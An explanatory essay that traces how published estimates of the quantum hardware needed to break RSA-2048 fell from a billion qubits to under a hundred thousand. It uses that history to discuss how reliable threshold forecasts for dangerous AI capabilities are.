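# Falling resource estimates for breaking RSA and what they teach about forecasting AI thresholds

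## RSA, Shor's algorithm and what a resource estimate counts

RSA is a method for encrypting messages and signing documents. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. Each user publishes a very large number that is the product of two primes, and keeps the primes secret. In RSA-2048, a common default, the public number is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. Anyone who found the primes could read the user's messages and forge the user's signature, but ordinary computers cannot find them in any useful time.

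In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. No such machine existed then, and none has yet broken a key in use. Researchers' estimates of how large the machine would have to be have since fallen. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* lists estimates of a billion quantum bits, or qubits, in 2012, 20 million in 2019 and one million in 2025, when machines with comparable error rates had between 100 and 1,000. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide how soon to move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature schemes that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack. They have to decide before the machine exists, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

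The calculations are also a thirty-year record of experts estimating what it would take to gain a dangerous ability that nobody has yet. People estimating how much computing power a dangerous AI system would need are attempting something similar, with a much shorter record.

### Factoring as a search for a repeating pattern

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman worked through a small example in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The recipient keeps the primes 47 and 59 secret and publishes their product, 2773, together with the exponent 17. A sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the 17th power and transmits the remainder after division by 2773. The recipient reverses this with a second exponent, 157, which is easy to compute from 47 and 59 and, as far as anyone knows, hard to compute without them. Factoring 2773 by hand is easy, but according to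 NIST, the US standards institute, a conventional computer would need billions of years to factor large enough numbers.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, as Rivest and colleagues admitted. They instead gave a table of estimates based on the fastest method they knew. Factoring a 200-digit number would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 3.8 billion years at one microsecond per operation. Later quantum estimates are calculated the same way, by counting the steps of the best known method and multiplying by an assumed time per step. They are vulnerable in the same way too, because somebody may find a better method.

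Shor's algorithm finds factors indirectly, by finding how often a sequence of remainders repeats. Aaronson, in *Shor, I'll do it*, illustrates this with the powers of 2 and the number 15. Dividing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of that period is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For 21, Ruml's lecture slides give the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, so the period is six. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8, which has 7 and 9 on either side. 7 is a factor of 21, and 9 shares the factor 3 with it.

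The period r helps find the factors because 2^r leaves remainder 1 when divided by the target number, so 2^r − 1 is a multiple of the target. If r is even, this multiple splits into (2^(r/2) − 1) × (2^(r/2) + 1), and the target's factors are usually divided between the two brackets. If r is odd, or one bracket contains both factors, the algorithm starts again with another base in place of 2. For a product of two primes, a random base succeeds at least half the time.

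Mathematicians knew this reduction by 1976, but it did not help because the period for a 617-digit number can itself run to hundreds of digits, and ordinary computers have no known fast way to find it. Shor gave a fast method for quantum computers in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. A qubit can hold a blend of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and a row of qubits can hold a superposition of a vast number of exponents. The machine computes the remainders for all of them together. Reading out the result at that point would yield one random entry, so Shor's method first applies a Fourier transform, the operation that picks the frequencies out of a sound wave. Most of the possible readings then cancel, and the period can be worked out from those that remain. In his example, with a period of 10 and 256 possible readings, the readings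 cluster near multiples of 25.6, and an ordinary computer uses them to recover the 10.

By Shor's count, doubling the length of the number multiplies the quantum work by a little more than four, while the work for the best ordinary method grows faster than any fixed power of the length. These growth rates don't determine how big a machine any particular key would need. "Currently, nobody knows how to build a quantum computer," Shor wrote in the same paper. He feared that contact with the surroundings would destroy the superposition and that small inaccuracies would add up over a long calculation. Both problems get worse with size, so he allowed that small quantum computers might be possible while large ones ran into fundamental difficulties.

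### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is one hardware device that holds quantum information, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped ion. Physical qubits make frequent errors, and estimates usually assume one per thousand operations. Factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations even by optimistic counts, so without error correction the computation would go wrong almost immediately.

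An error-correcting code combines many unreliable qubits into one reliable unit, called a logical qubit. It spreads one qubit's information over the group and repeatedly measures relations among the members, which reveals errors without revealing the data. Jaques (2025), in *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, says the whole field is betting that a thousand qubits with error rates ten times lower than today's are much easier to build than a single qubit with an error rate a billion times lower. Fault tolerance means computing on logical qubits so that the machine corrects errors faster than they accumulate.

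Most estimates up to 2025 assume the surface code. It arranges qubits on a flat grid and needs connections only between neighbours, which suits how engineers build superconducting chips. Widening the grid suppresses errors exponentially, while the number of qubits grows only with the square of the width. The overhead is still large. Jaques puts it at 881 physical qubits for each logical one, compared with perhaps 14 for LDPC codes, a newer family. But LDPC codes require connections between distant qubits, and when Jaques spoke it was unclear how to compute on data stored in them.

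### The four parts of an estimate

A resource estimate is a calculation of what a quantum computer would need to perform a given task. A full estimate gives the number of qubits, the number of operations, the running time and the hardware assumptions behind all three. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives figures of 20 million physical qubits, 2.7 billion Toffoli operations and eight hours. It assumes a flat grid of qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, a round of error checking every microsecond and a control computer that reacts within ten microseconds.

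A Toffoli operation flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and arithmetic circuits consist largely of these operations. The surface code cannot perform a Toffoli directly. The machine has to prepare special states for each one in a dedicated area, so the Toffoli uses more resources than any other logical operation. Resource estimates therefore use the Toffoli count to measure the work a computation requires.

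Qubit and operation counts belong to the logical half of an estimate, which is mathematics. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that half of the 2019 estimate into a computer-checked theorem, starting from 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffolis per run. It leaves noise, error correction and scheduling to other models. Accounting for these turns 6,190 logical qubits into 20 million physical ones, more than 3,200 for each, and depends on hardware that nobody has built.

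Running time matters because a designer can use fewer qubits by letting the machine run longer. Gidney and Ekerå also estimated a smaller version of their machine, with a fifth fewer qubits (16 million), that would run for six days instead of eight hours. Multiplying physical qubits by days gives qubit-days, a rough measure of the total resources used. The smaller version needs about 90 million qubit-days, some fifteen times the roughly 6 million needed by the eight-hour version.

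The Toffoli count can mislead in the same way. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) uses similar hardware assumptions and estimates 2.7 days on just under a million physical qubits, or 16 hours on 3.2 million. Its design with the fewest Toffolis, 0.83 billion, takes 26 hours, which is longer than the 16-hour design.

### A textbook conversion, and how far to trust it

Campbell, Rines and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives*, show how one gets from logical to physical qubits with nothing but formulas. They start from a rule of thumb of two logical qubits per bit, which makes 4,096 for RSA-2048, and about 340 billion operations. To survive that many, each logical operation should fail less than once in a trillion. For a surface code of width d, with a physical error rate p, they take the logical error rate to be

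0.03 × (p / 0.0057)^((d+1)/2).

The 0.0057 is the break-even point, the physical error rate above which a wider grid no longer helps. At p = 0.001, the smallest odd width that meets the target is 27. A 27 by 27 square holds 729 physical qubits, so the total is 4,096 × 729, or about 3.0 million. The time estimate assumes 100 billion successive steps, each with 27 rounds of error checking at a microsecond per round. Allowing for ten attempts, that comes to roughly ten months.

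They call this an oversimplified toy example. Its 729 physical qubits per logical qubit cover only those that hold data. Gidney and Ekerå allow 2(d+1)² per logical qubit, which includes the qubits that do the checking. At width 27 that is 1,568, which raises the total to 6.4 million, still without the qubits needed to make the special states. The example also overestimates in some ways. Its 340 billion operations match the count for a 2012 design, over a hundred times the 2.7 billion Toffolis of 2019. It also treats all logical qubits alike, whereas Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, stores idle ones in 430 physical qubits each and gives active ones 1,352. The example's total of three million falls between the published totals for 2019 and 2025 only by luck.

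The toy formula is more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on the hardware assumptions. Nasir and Ahmad (2026), in *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates*, object to the customary error rate of 0.1%. The large superconducting chips they list have error rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, and they take 0.4% as typical. At 0.4%, the width in the formula rises from 27 to 137, and the total rises from 3 million physical qubits to about 77 million. The increase is smaller in their much fuller calculation, where the middle estimate for RSA-2048 is 4.6 times the conventional one and the 90% range spans a factor of about forty.

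A reader who sees only the figure of 20 million qubits can't tell how much it depends on hardware improving. In the estimate's defense, the 0.1% error rate describes a machine that would be built for the purpose, and today's chips will improve. Gidney and Ekerå also offered only "ballpark figures".

The speed of the hardware matters as much. Campbell and colleagues give a microsecond per round for superconducting qubits and a millisecond for qubits made of single atoms. At a millisecond per round, their estimated runtime grows from ten months to more than 800 years. Other assumptions lower the qubit count. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses LDPC codes and estimates 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593, for devices designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare. Neither number is directly comparable with the 2019 estimate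 of 20 million, which assumes a different machine.

### From an estimate to a forecast

None of these calculations includes a date. Predicting one also requires a guess about how fast the hardware will grow. The result is a threshold forecast, which predicts that some ability will arrive when a measurable resource reaches a stated level. In 2025, Jaques made such a forecast by assuming that the number of qubits would double every eighteen months while error rates approached 0.1%. He set the requirement at 20 million qubits and got a date of 2052.

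The number of qubits required can also fall. Later that year, Gidney's estimate cut it about twentyfold, to under a million, with the hardware assumptions unchanged. That is a little over four doublings, or about six and a half years of hardware progress at Jaques's growth rate. Jaques had expected something like this and told his audience that RSA was probably easier to break than the 20 million figure suggested. Forecasters who track only the gradual, public progress of chips will miss sudden drops in the requirement.

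In AI, people usually count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As with breaking RSA, the available resources grow while the requirement falls. Developers buy more and faster chips, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with fewer resources, lowers the compute a given ability requires. Some laws already attach duties to a fixed level of training compute. But Shor's algorithm is a definite list of steps that anyone can count, and a pair of factors is either right or wrong. Nobody has such a list for an AI system that could, say, run a damaging cyberattack unaided, so estimates have to come from measurements on existing models, and people can disagree about whether a model has the ability at all.

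Estimates of the resources needed to break RSA fell about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025, even though the task is exactly defined and the algorithm is known. It is therefore unclear how far to trust an estimate of the computing power that a dangerous AI capability needs.

The other question is how much weight to give the demand for a working example, however small, before taking a claimed future ability seriously. Quantum computers factored 15 in 2001. *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (Gidney, 2025) acknowledged that they still had not factored 21 by August 2025, and some people took this as proof that the field had made no progress. Sceptics of AI risk make a similar demand when they ask to see the danger first. The answer depends on whether small examples reliably appear before large ones, and on how much time the small ones leave to act.

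## Theoretical estimates for one fixed kind of quantum computer, 1994 to 2026

Estimates for breaking RSA-2048 are comparable only if they assume roughly the same machine. Gidney compared his 2025 estimate with five earlier ones, from 2012 to 2019, that meet this condition. All six assume the surface code and an error rate of 0.1%, and all but one assume a grid in which qubits interact only with their neighbours. The two latest also assume one round of error checking every microsecond. The other four assume different times, from 0.2 to 10 microseconds per round, and this distorts the comparison more than is apparent from the headline figures.

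The hardware barely changes across the series, so the fall in the number of qubits came from both better methods and letting the machine run longer.

### Before 2012

Several early designs for Shor's algorithm give counts of logical qubits and operations but no hardware estimates. Gidney and Ekerå calculated what these designs would need for RSA-2048. A 1996 design by Vedral, Barenco and Ekert uses seven logical qubits per bit of the key, about 14,300 in all, and 690 billion Toffoli gates. Beauregard's 2002 design uses just over two logical qubits per bit, about 4,100 in all, but needs about 600 trillion Toffoli gates, almost 900 times as many.

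*Distributed Quantum Computation Architecture Using Semiconductor Nanophotonics* (2009) gives the earliest hardware estimate in their comparison, 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 409 days. It doesn't belong in the series because it assumes an error rate of 0.2%, a round of error checking every 49 microseconds and a chip on which only 40% of the devices work. Some of the same people then designed a machine with rounds about two hundred times faster, and their next estimate was far lower. Much of the drop came from assuming faster hardware, though on a chart it would look like progress in methods.

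### 2012: a billion qubits, nearly all of them in factories

The next estimate came from Jones, Van Meter and colleagues in *Layered architecture for quantum computing* (2010, published in a journal in 2012). They calculated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take 454 million physical qubits and 1.81 days. Gidney and Ekerå later derived the 2,048-bit figure now attributed to Jones and colleagues, 620 million qubits for ten days.

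The estimate of a billion physical qubits comes from *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012). It assumes a 2,000-bit number, slightly shorter than an RSA-2048 key, and a design with two logical qubits per bit. That makes 4,000 logical qubits at 14,500 physical qubits each, or 58 million. The design performs about 300 billion Toffolis one after another, and each uses up seven magic states, which are specially prepared states that the surface code requires. The machine must therefore produce 2.2 trillion magic states in the 26.7 hours that the computation lasts. Each production area, or factory, covers 800,000 physical qubits, and the machine needs about 1,200 factories to keep up. The factories need 960 million physical qubits in all, and the 58 million for data bring the total to about a billion.

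So the data took up less than 6% of the machine. Shrinking the factories, or reducing the number of magic states the arithmetic consumed, would cut the total almost in proportion, while shrinking the data storage would barely change it. For the same reason, an error in the paper had little effect on the total. Gidney and Ekerå point out that Fowler and colleagues overlooked a register, so the design needs three logical qubits per bit. The 2,000 missing logical qubits add 29 million physical qubits, or about 3%.

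The 2012 estimate by Fowler and colleagues is a billion qubits. Their paper's only other total is 130 million, for hardware with an error rate ten times lower. Readers tracing the 2012 figure may come across 220 million instead. The paper has a figure of 2.2 × 10⁸ in an appendix, but this is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of error-checking rounds, a measure of the effort of purifying one magic state rather than the size of the machine. *Quantum computation with realistic magic state factories* (O'Gorman and Campbell, 2016) gives a count of 218 million physical qubits, but that covers the factories alone.

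### 2016 to early 2019: cheaper factories

A factory takes in many faulty magic states, tests them against one another and puts out fewer, better ones. O'Gorman and Campbell found that, for some of the most efficient recipes, earlier researchers had overestimated the chance of a fault somewhere in a batch by adding up the error rates of the individual states. In these recipes, a surviving error almost always has a partner, so the faults are concentrated in fewer batches. When an error shows up in one part of the factory, the operator can also infer that it probably has a partner elsewhere and throw out the whole group. With both effects taken into account, a factory that uses fewer resources is good enough.

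Their estimate of 218 million qubits is hard to compare with the others because it is the only one that allows links between distant qubits, rather than only between neighbours on a grid. It also leaves out the qubits that do the error checking, and including them would double the count on many machines. The run takes 3.7 days, with a round of error checking every ten microseconds. Gidney and Ekerå add 13 million qubits for the data and list the estimate as 230 million.

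In February 2019, Gheorghiu and Mosca estimated in *Benchmarking the quantum cryptanalysis of symmetric, public-key and hash-based cryptographic schemes* that breaking RSA would take 172 million physical qubits and 24 hours. The arithmetic had changed little since 2012, and the saving came mostly from a different way of making logical qubits interact. In the 2012 design, a logical qubit was a pair of holes in one large sheet of surface code, and the machine performed an operation by moving one hole around another. In the newer technique, lattice surgery, each logical qubit is a separate patch, and neighbouring patches interact by merging along an edge and splitting again. This cut the space needed to make magic states about fivefold and the time by a somewhat smaller factor.

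### May 2019: less arithmetic

Three months later the estimate fell to 20 million qubits. Gidney and Ekerå kept the same hardware assumptions, except that error-checking rounds took five times as long, and reduced the amount of arithmetic. They used Ekerå and Johan Håstad's variant of Shor's algorithm, which has a shorter exponent and so needs fewer multiplications. They replaced groups of multiplications with lookups in tables that an ordinary computer prepares beforehand. They also accepted small, bounded errors in exchange for simpler additions, and split long additions into pieces that run in parallel. The Toffoli count fell from 340 billion in the 2012 design to 2.7 billion. This required far fewer magic states, so 28 factories of an improved type were enough, compared with 1,200 in Fowler and colleagues' design.

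They also recalculated the older designs as if each used 2019 error correction, which separates progress in arithmetic from progress in error correction. On that basis, the 2012 arithmetic needs 850 million qubit-days and their own needs 5.9 million, so better arithmetic alone reduced the estimate by a factor of more than 140.

The same recalculation gives 250 million qubit-days for a design that Christof Zalka published in 1998, less than a third of the figure for the 2012 design. The best-known hardware estimate of 2012 therefore did not use the most efficient arithmetic already published. Fowler and colleagues had no particular reason to use it, because they were writing an introduction to the surface code and factoring was their illustration. They chose a design with few logical qubits, which turned out to account for a small part of the resources required. Some of the fall in estimates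 after 2012 probably occurred because people had begun trying to lower them. Any series that starts from a rough illustration will make early progress look faster than the underlying knowledge was improving.

### The lost floor of one logical qubit per bit

By 2019 the stored data was no longer negligible, and its size seemed to have a lower limit. The remainders in Shor's algorithm can be as long as the public number, so RSA-2048 seemed to need at least 2,048 logical qubits to hold one. According to Gidney, no known design used fewer than one and a half logical qubits per bit, and people widely assumed that the minimum was one per bit. He calls the assumption anecdotal. It rested on an intuition about arithmetic, and nobody had proved it.

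Alexander May and Lars Schlieper weakened it in 2019 by showing that, in principle, the algorithm needs only a single qubit of output. Their result was of little practical use at the time because every known way of computing that qubit required intermediate values of the full length. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to avoid those full-length values. Their method works with remainders after division by many small primes. Each remainder fits into a small, reusable workspace, and the method uses them to build up an approximation to the long remainder. The approximation is good enough for finding the period, so the machine never has to hold the long remainder itself.

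One drawback of the method is that it has to keep the whole exponent in memory, whereas older designs feed it in a little at a time and reuse the same few qubits. But Ekerå and Håstad had shown in 2017 that an exponent slightly longer than half the key is enough for RSA. The total was therefore a little over half a logical qubit per bit of the key, or just over 1,000 for RSA-2048.

The 2024 method cut the estimate for RSA-2048 twentyfold within about a year, although it looked like a curiosity at first. It needed about 2 trillion Toffolis, roughly a thousand times as many as the 2019 design, to reduce the number of logical qubits by a factor of six, a trade Gidney calls strikingly inefficient. A forecaster looking for the next breakthrough would more likely have chosen Oded Regev's algorithm of August 2023, which Communications of the ACM's *A Quantum Leap in Factoring* presented as the greatest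 theoretical advance on Shor in more than 25 years. Regev reduced the rate at which the number of operations grows, from roughly the square of the key's length to its 1.5th power. But slower growth guarantees an advantage only for long enough keys. In Ekerå's preliminary analysis, existing versions of Shor's algorithm require less computation than an improved form of Regev's for keys of 2,048 bits, and still do at 8,192. Regev's algorithm has not yet changed the estimate for RSA-2048.

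In the same article, Ekerå warned that significant improvements were hard to find because Shor's original algorithms were already very efficient. This was a fair description of the number of operations, since the 2025 design uses more Toffolis than the 2019 one, but a poor guide to the number of qubits.

### 2025: under a million

Gidney cut the Toffoli count of the 2024 method from 2 trillion to 6.5 billion, a little over twice the count of the 2019 design. The new design uses 1,409 logical qubits, compared with 6,190 in the 2019 design. At any moment, 1,280 of the 1,409 hold the exponent and are mostly idle.

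The other half of the work was in error correction. Gidney packs the idle logical qubits about three times more densely by adding a second layer of error checks across groups of patches. Google notes that a second layer normally raises the overhead, and its researchers only found a good combination in 2023. Magic state cultivation, a technique from 2024, replaces the first and bulkiest stage of purification. Each factory now covers 12 patches of the grid, down from 120 in 2019.

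The physical total of 897,864 qubits includes about 550,000 for idle data, 177,000 for active data and 170,000 for the factories and the workspace around them. These figures allow a rough split of the drop from 20 million. Storing the idle data at the ordinary density would take 1.2 million more qubits, and six factories of the old size would add another 0.9 million. The new algorithm with the old error correction would therefore need about 3 million qubits, assuming the old factories were fast enough. By this estimate, the algorithm and the slower run, which lets six factories do the work of 28, reduced the total from 20 million to 3 million, a factor of nearly seven. Better error correction reduced it further to 0.9 million, a factor of a little over three.

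The two parts of this split are not fully independent. Dense storage only suits idle qubits, which made up a far smaller share of the 2019 design. The 2023 error-correction result became valuable for factoring because of an algorithm published later.

Gidney rounds up throughout. He reports a million qubits instead of 900,000 because he worries that the dense storage may perform slightly worse in one phase of the computation, and he leaves its detailed simulation to future work. He also assumes that every addition takes as long as the longest one. Each run takes about twelve hours, and factoring a number takes nine runs on average. With an allowance for failed runs, the total is 4.96 days, which he reports as less than a week. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again under the same hardware assumptions, though designs for other hardware have since required fewer.

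### How fast the number fell

The estimated number of qubits fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019, a factor of 50. That is 5.6 halvings in seven years, or one every 1.2 years. The estimate then fell to one million in 2025, which is 4.3 halvings in six years, or one every 1.4 years. An estimate of 220 million dates from 2016, and the fall from there to 20 million in 2019 gives a halving time of about 0.9 years. Misdating that estimate to 2012 would give 3.5 halvings in seven years, or one every two years.

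The estimates did not fall steadily, although 1.2 and 1.4 are close enough that a forecaster could easily extend the line. More than half of the first period's halvings took place between February and May 2019. Gidney's chart then has no new point for six years, after which the estimate drops twentyfold at once. A forecast from the trend would have been too low for most of those six years and roughly right at the end.

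The qubit count also does not include running time, so the table gives each estimate in qubit-days, first on its own assumptions and then adjusted to a common pace of one microsecond per round. The adjustment is proportional, because a machine whose rounds are five times slower needs five times as long, or about five times as many factories to finish in the same time.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits (millions) | Days | Microseconds per round | Qubit-days (millions) | Qubit-days at 1 microsecond (millions) |
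|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, as later extended | 620 | 10 | 0.25 | 6,200 | 25,000 |
| Fowler and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| O'Gorman and Campbell, with data added | 230 | 3.7 | 10 | 850 | 85 |
| Gheorghiu and Mosca | 170 | 1 | 0.2 | 170 | 850 |
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 | 0.31 | 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Gidney | 0.9 | 4.96 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For the 2012 estimate, the table uses the paper's own assumption of 200 nanoseconds per round, although Gidney and Ekerå list it as one microsecond. The 2012 and 2019 estimates assume the same error rate but different speeds, although Google describes them as resting on the same physical assumptions. At equal speed, the estimated resources fell by a factor of about 900 between 2012 and 2019, while the qubit count alone fell by a factor of 50. The adjusted figure for O'Gorman and Campbell is low partly because they used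 long-range links and left out some qubits.

After 2019, by contrast, most of the drop in qubits came from accepting a longer run. The 2019 estimate's rounded headline figures, 20 million qubits for eight hours, multiply to 6.7 million qubit-days, and the unrounded figure is 5.9 million. Gidney's machine needs 4.5 million. Qubit-days therefore fell by between a quarter and a third in six years, a halving time of ten to fifteen years. Over the same period, the number of qubits fell more than twentyfold and the run became about fifteen times longer.

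The 2019 design did not allow that trade, since stretching its run to six days saved only a fifth of the qubits. Six years later, a run of about the same length needs 0.9 million qubits instead of 16 million, and a twentieth of the qubit-days. Progress therefore looks modest if we compare the designs that use the fewest qubit-days in each year, but large if we compare designs that run for several days.

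Whether speed or qubit count matters more depends on the threat. The 2019 machine could break about 1,100 keys a year and the 2025 machine about 74, which is a serious loss for an attacker who wants to read everyone's traffic. But five days is as good as eight hours for an attacker who wants a particular government's signing key. The date on which that attack becomes possible depends on the smallest machine that can finish in tolerable time. A threshold forecast estimates that date, so qubit count is the right measure for it, provided the forecaster remembers that the machine at the threshold would be slow.

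### November 2026: the same machine, somewhat faster

Sharma and Lau kept Gidney's surface-code model and worked on the arithmetic. His design handles thousands of small primes one after another, and for each one it looks up a table entry using the same portion of the exponent. They let several primes share a lookup and keep some intermediate results for longer, which makes those results easier to erase. Their design for just under a million physical qubits takes 2.66 days.

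The like-for-like saving is 14%, because their benchmark puts Gidney's own settings at 3.10 days. Compared with Gidney's figure of 4.96 days, the saving is almost half. The Toffoli count falls from 5.88 billion to 2.99 billion, but they report that retuning the older approach, with no sharing between primes, would already have brought it to 3.94 billion, about two thirds of the reduction. They estimated these figures by sampling parts of the computation, eight times for each design, and extrapolated one allowance for errors.

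The 16-hour design on 3.2 million qubits may be the more important result. It takes twice as long as the 2019 machine but uses less than a sixth of the qubits, for a total of about 2.1 million qubit-days, roughly a third of the 2019 total. The reduction in qubits since 2019 no longer depends mainly on accepting a longer running time.

Researchers have begun to use AI in this work. Li and colleagues' compiler uses a language model to guide its search for designs that need fewer resources, and they report totals below a billion Toffolis. Sharma and Lau borrow several of their techniques.

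### What a proof can settle

AI also did much of the work on the computer-checked version of the 2019 estimate, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026. Software agents read the sources, wrote definitions and proofs in the proof language Lean, and repaired them when they failed. People checked whether the formal statements matched the scientific ones. The theorem is that there exists a quantum algorithm that finds a factor of an RSA-2048 number with a probability of at least two thirds, using 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffolis.

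The 8.1 billion is the total for three runs of 2.7 billion each. The counts for each run come from Gidney and Ekerå's design, but the success guarantee comes from the textbook form of Shor's algorithm, in which an attempt fails at most half the time, so three in a row fail at most one time in eight. Gidney and Ekerå's paper gives a much stronger guarantee, with a chance above 99% of recovering the factors from a single correct run.

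This kind of checking is good at catching errors like the register left out in 2012, but it doesn't cover the conversion from logical to physical qubits. That step relies on formulas, simulations of small pieces and a good deal of engineering judgment, and only a working machine could test it as a whole.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether fewer qubits would be enough. No estimate in the series gives a lower limit either. Each describes a machine that would be large enough if its hardware assumptions held. Gheorghiu and Mosca based their estimate of 172 million qubits on the best circuits they knew of and said that further advances might reduce the overhead. They could not say by how much, and three months later the estimate fell by a factor of more than eight.

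Earlier estimates were far higher than Gidney's even when they assumed much more reliable hardware. Fowler and colleagues estimated that devices ten times more reliable would still need 130 million qubits, over 140 times Gidney's figure for the ordinary error rate. Gheorghiu and Mosca considered an error rate a hundred times lower than the ordinary one and estimated 9.78 million qubits for a one-day run. Six years later, Gidney estimated less than a tenth as many for a five-day run at the ordinary error rate.

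## Estimates for other machines, and a result published without its method

Gidney ended his May 2025 paper by saying that, without changing the physical assumptions, he saw no way to cut the number of qubits another tenfold and could not plausibly claim that a hundred thousand noisy qubits would break RSA-2048. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by a group at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, put the requirement at just under 100,000 physical qubits running for a month.

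The Sydney group kept Gidney's error rate and timings but dropped his square grid, on which each qubit connects only to its neighbours. Their abstract lists only the assumptions they kept, so a reader comparing the two abstracts could easily conclude that Gidney was wrong.

Taken literally, his statement was right. The best design for his kind of grid, which Sharma and Lau published in November 2026, still needs just under a million qubits. But he also added a saying common among cryptographers, that attacks always get better. He supported a draft NIST timetable for abandoning vulnerable systems between 2030 and 2035, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

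But anyone who used his statement for planning would probably have dropped the condition, because a government that wants to know when RSA-2048 will be broken does not care whether the machine has a square grid. There was also good reason to expect other codes to do better. Jaques had described the promise of LDPC codes in 2025, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* (2026) that he had already "baked in" the assumption that better codes would bring further cuts. An expert's failure to see how to improve a design is good evidence about designs of that type but weak evidence about others.

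### Four new estimates

LDPC codes let error checks connect distant qubits, so one block can hold many logical qubits, while a surface-code patch holds one. Computing on such tightly packed data was difficult. In the Pinnacle design, each block would have extra qubits that let the machine measure any combination of the logical qubits inside. A sequence of these measurements, with a supply of magic states, is enough to run the whole algorithm.

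The design needs about 98,000 physical qubits, a ninth of Gidney's 897,864, but takes six times as long. Its total of 2.9 million qubit-days is only about a third below his 4.5 million, so most of the drop in qubits comes from the longer run. Gidney's design could not get down to 98,000 qubits by running longer, because its idle data alone fills 550,000. On hardware that takes a millisecond per round, the Sydney group estimate 9.5 million qubits for a one-month run, or 2.7 million if the error rate is also ten times lower.

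The next estimate, in March, came from the Californian start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine whose qubits are single atoms, which laser beams hold in place and can move during the computation. Because any atom can be moved next to any other, the machine can use much denser codes than fixed wiring allows. Its storage uses about three and a half data atoms per logical qubit, plus other atoms to check for errors.

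The 10,000 in the title refers to a different kind of key, discussed below. For RSA-2048, the paper's smallest machine has 11,033 atoms. It performs Toffolis one at a time, at a millisecond per round, and would need about 120 years, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A design with 13,255 atoms takes less than a quarter as long per Toffoli and would need nearly 30 years. A third design, with about 102,000 atoms, performs up to 1,160 Toffolis at once and would finish in 97 days.

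Cain and colleagues call the figures for the fast design preliminary. The design uses codes they had not yet published, and it needs many logical measurements to run in parallel, though simulations had tested only about ten at a time. The estimate for the small design is better supported, but that machine would be useless to an attacker. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits who took no part in the work, told Physics World that the small design mostly assumes things that laboratories have demonstrated individually, while the fast one depends on more speculative advances.

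In May the estimate rose again. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, asked how to divide the work among several smaller machines, because they doubt that one module could hold several hundred thousand atoms. Their design has six processing modules of 61,250 atoms each and a memory of 110,000, for a total of 477,500. Only the memory uses an LDPC code. The estimate assumes that the links between modules create 100,000 pairs of entangled qubits per second, a rate taken from proposals. With such links, dividing the machine adds only about 10% to the running time.

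Xue and Covey's running time of 206 days covers a single run, and the algorithm needs 9.2 runs on average, so one machine would take a little over five years. Ten machines working in parallel would take 206 days but would need 4.8 million atoms in total. Xue and Covey say that they did not set out to predict the requirement accurately, and their count excludes the spare atoms needed to replace lost ones.

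In October, a group mostly at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, published the lowest estimate that an attacker could use. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic oscillation inside a superconducting circuit. Errors in qubits are generally bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, or phase flips, which disturb the relation between the two parts of a superposition. Adding photons to the oscillation makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the machine only needs to correct phase flips, so it can use a much smaller error-correcting code.

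On that basis, the estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* is 22,593 physical qubits and 3.14 days, both lower than Gidney's. It requires each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. The interval has to be so long because one run uses 22,593 qubits for almost eight hours, or about twenty qubit-years. At one flip per qubit per century, bit flips would lengthen the three-day job by about 11%.

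The estimate stays far below Gidney's when any one of three assumptions is relaxed on its own. If bit flips come about once an hour, an extra layer of correction raises the total to about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips, from 0.05% to the customary 0.1%, raises it from 22,593 to 25,673, and doing without LDPC codes raises it to 49,649.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Date | Physical qubits | Running time | Time per round | Qubit-days (millions) | Main assumption |
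|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, for comparison | May 2025 | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 1 microsecond | 4.5 | Square grid, surface code |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | February 2026 | 98,000 | 1 month | 1 microsecond | 2.9 | Computing on LDPC codes with longer connections |
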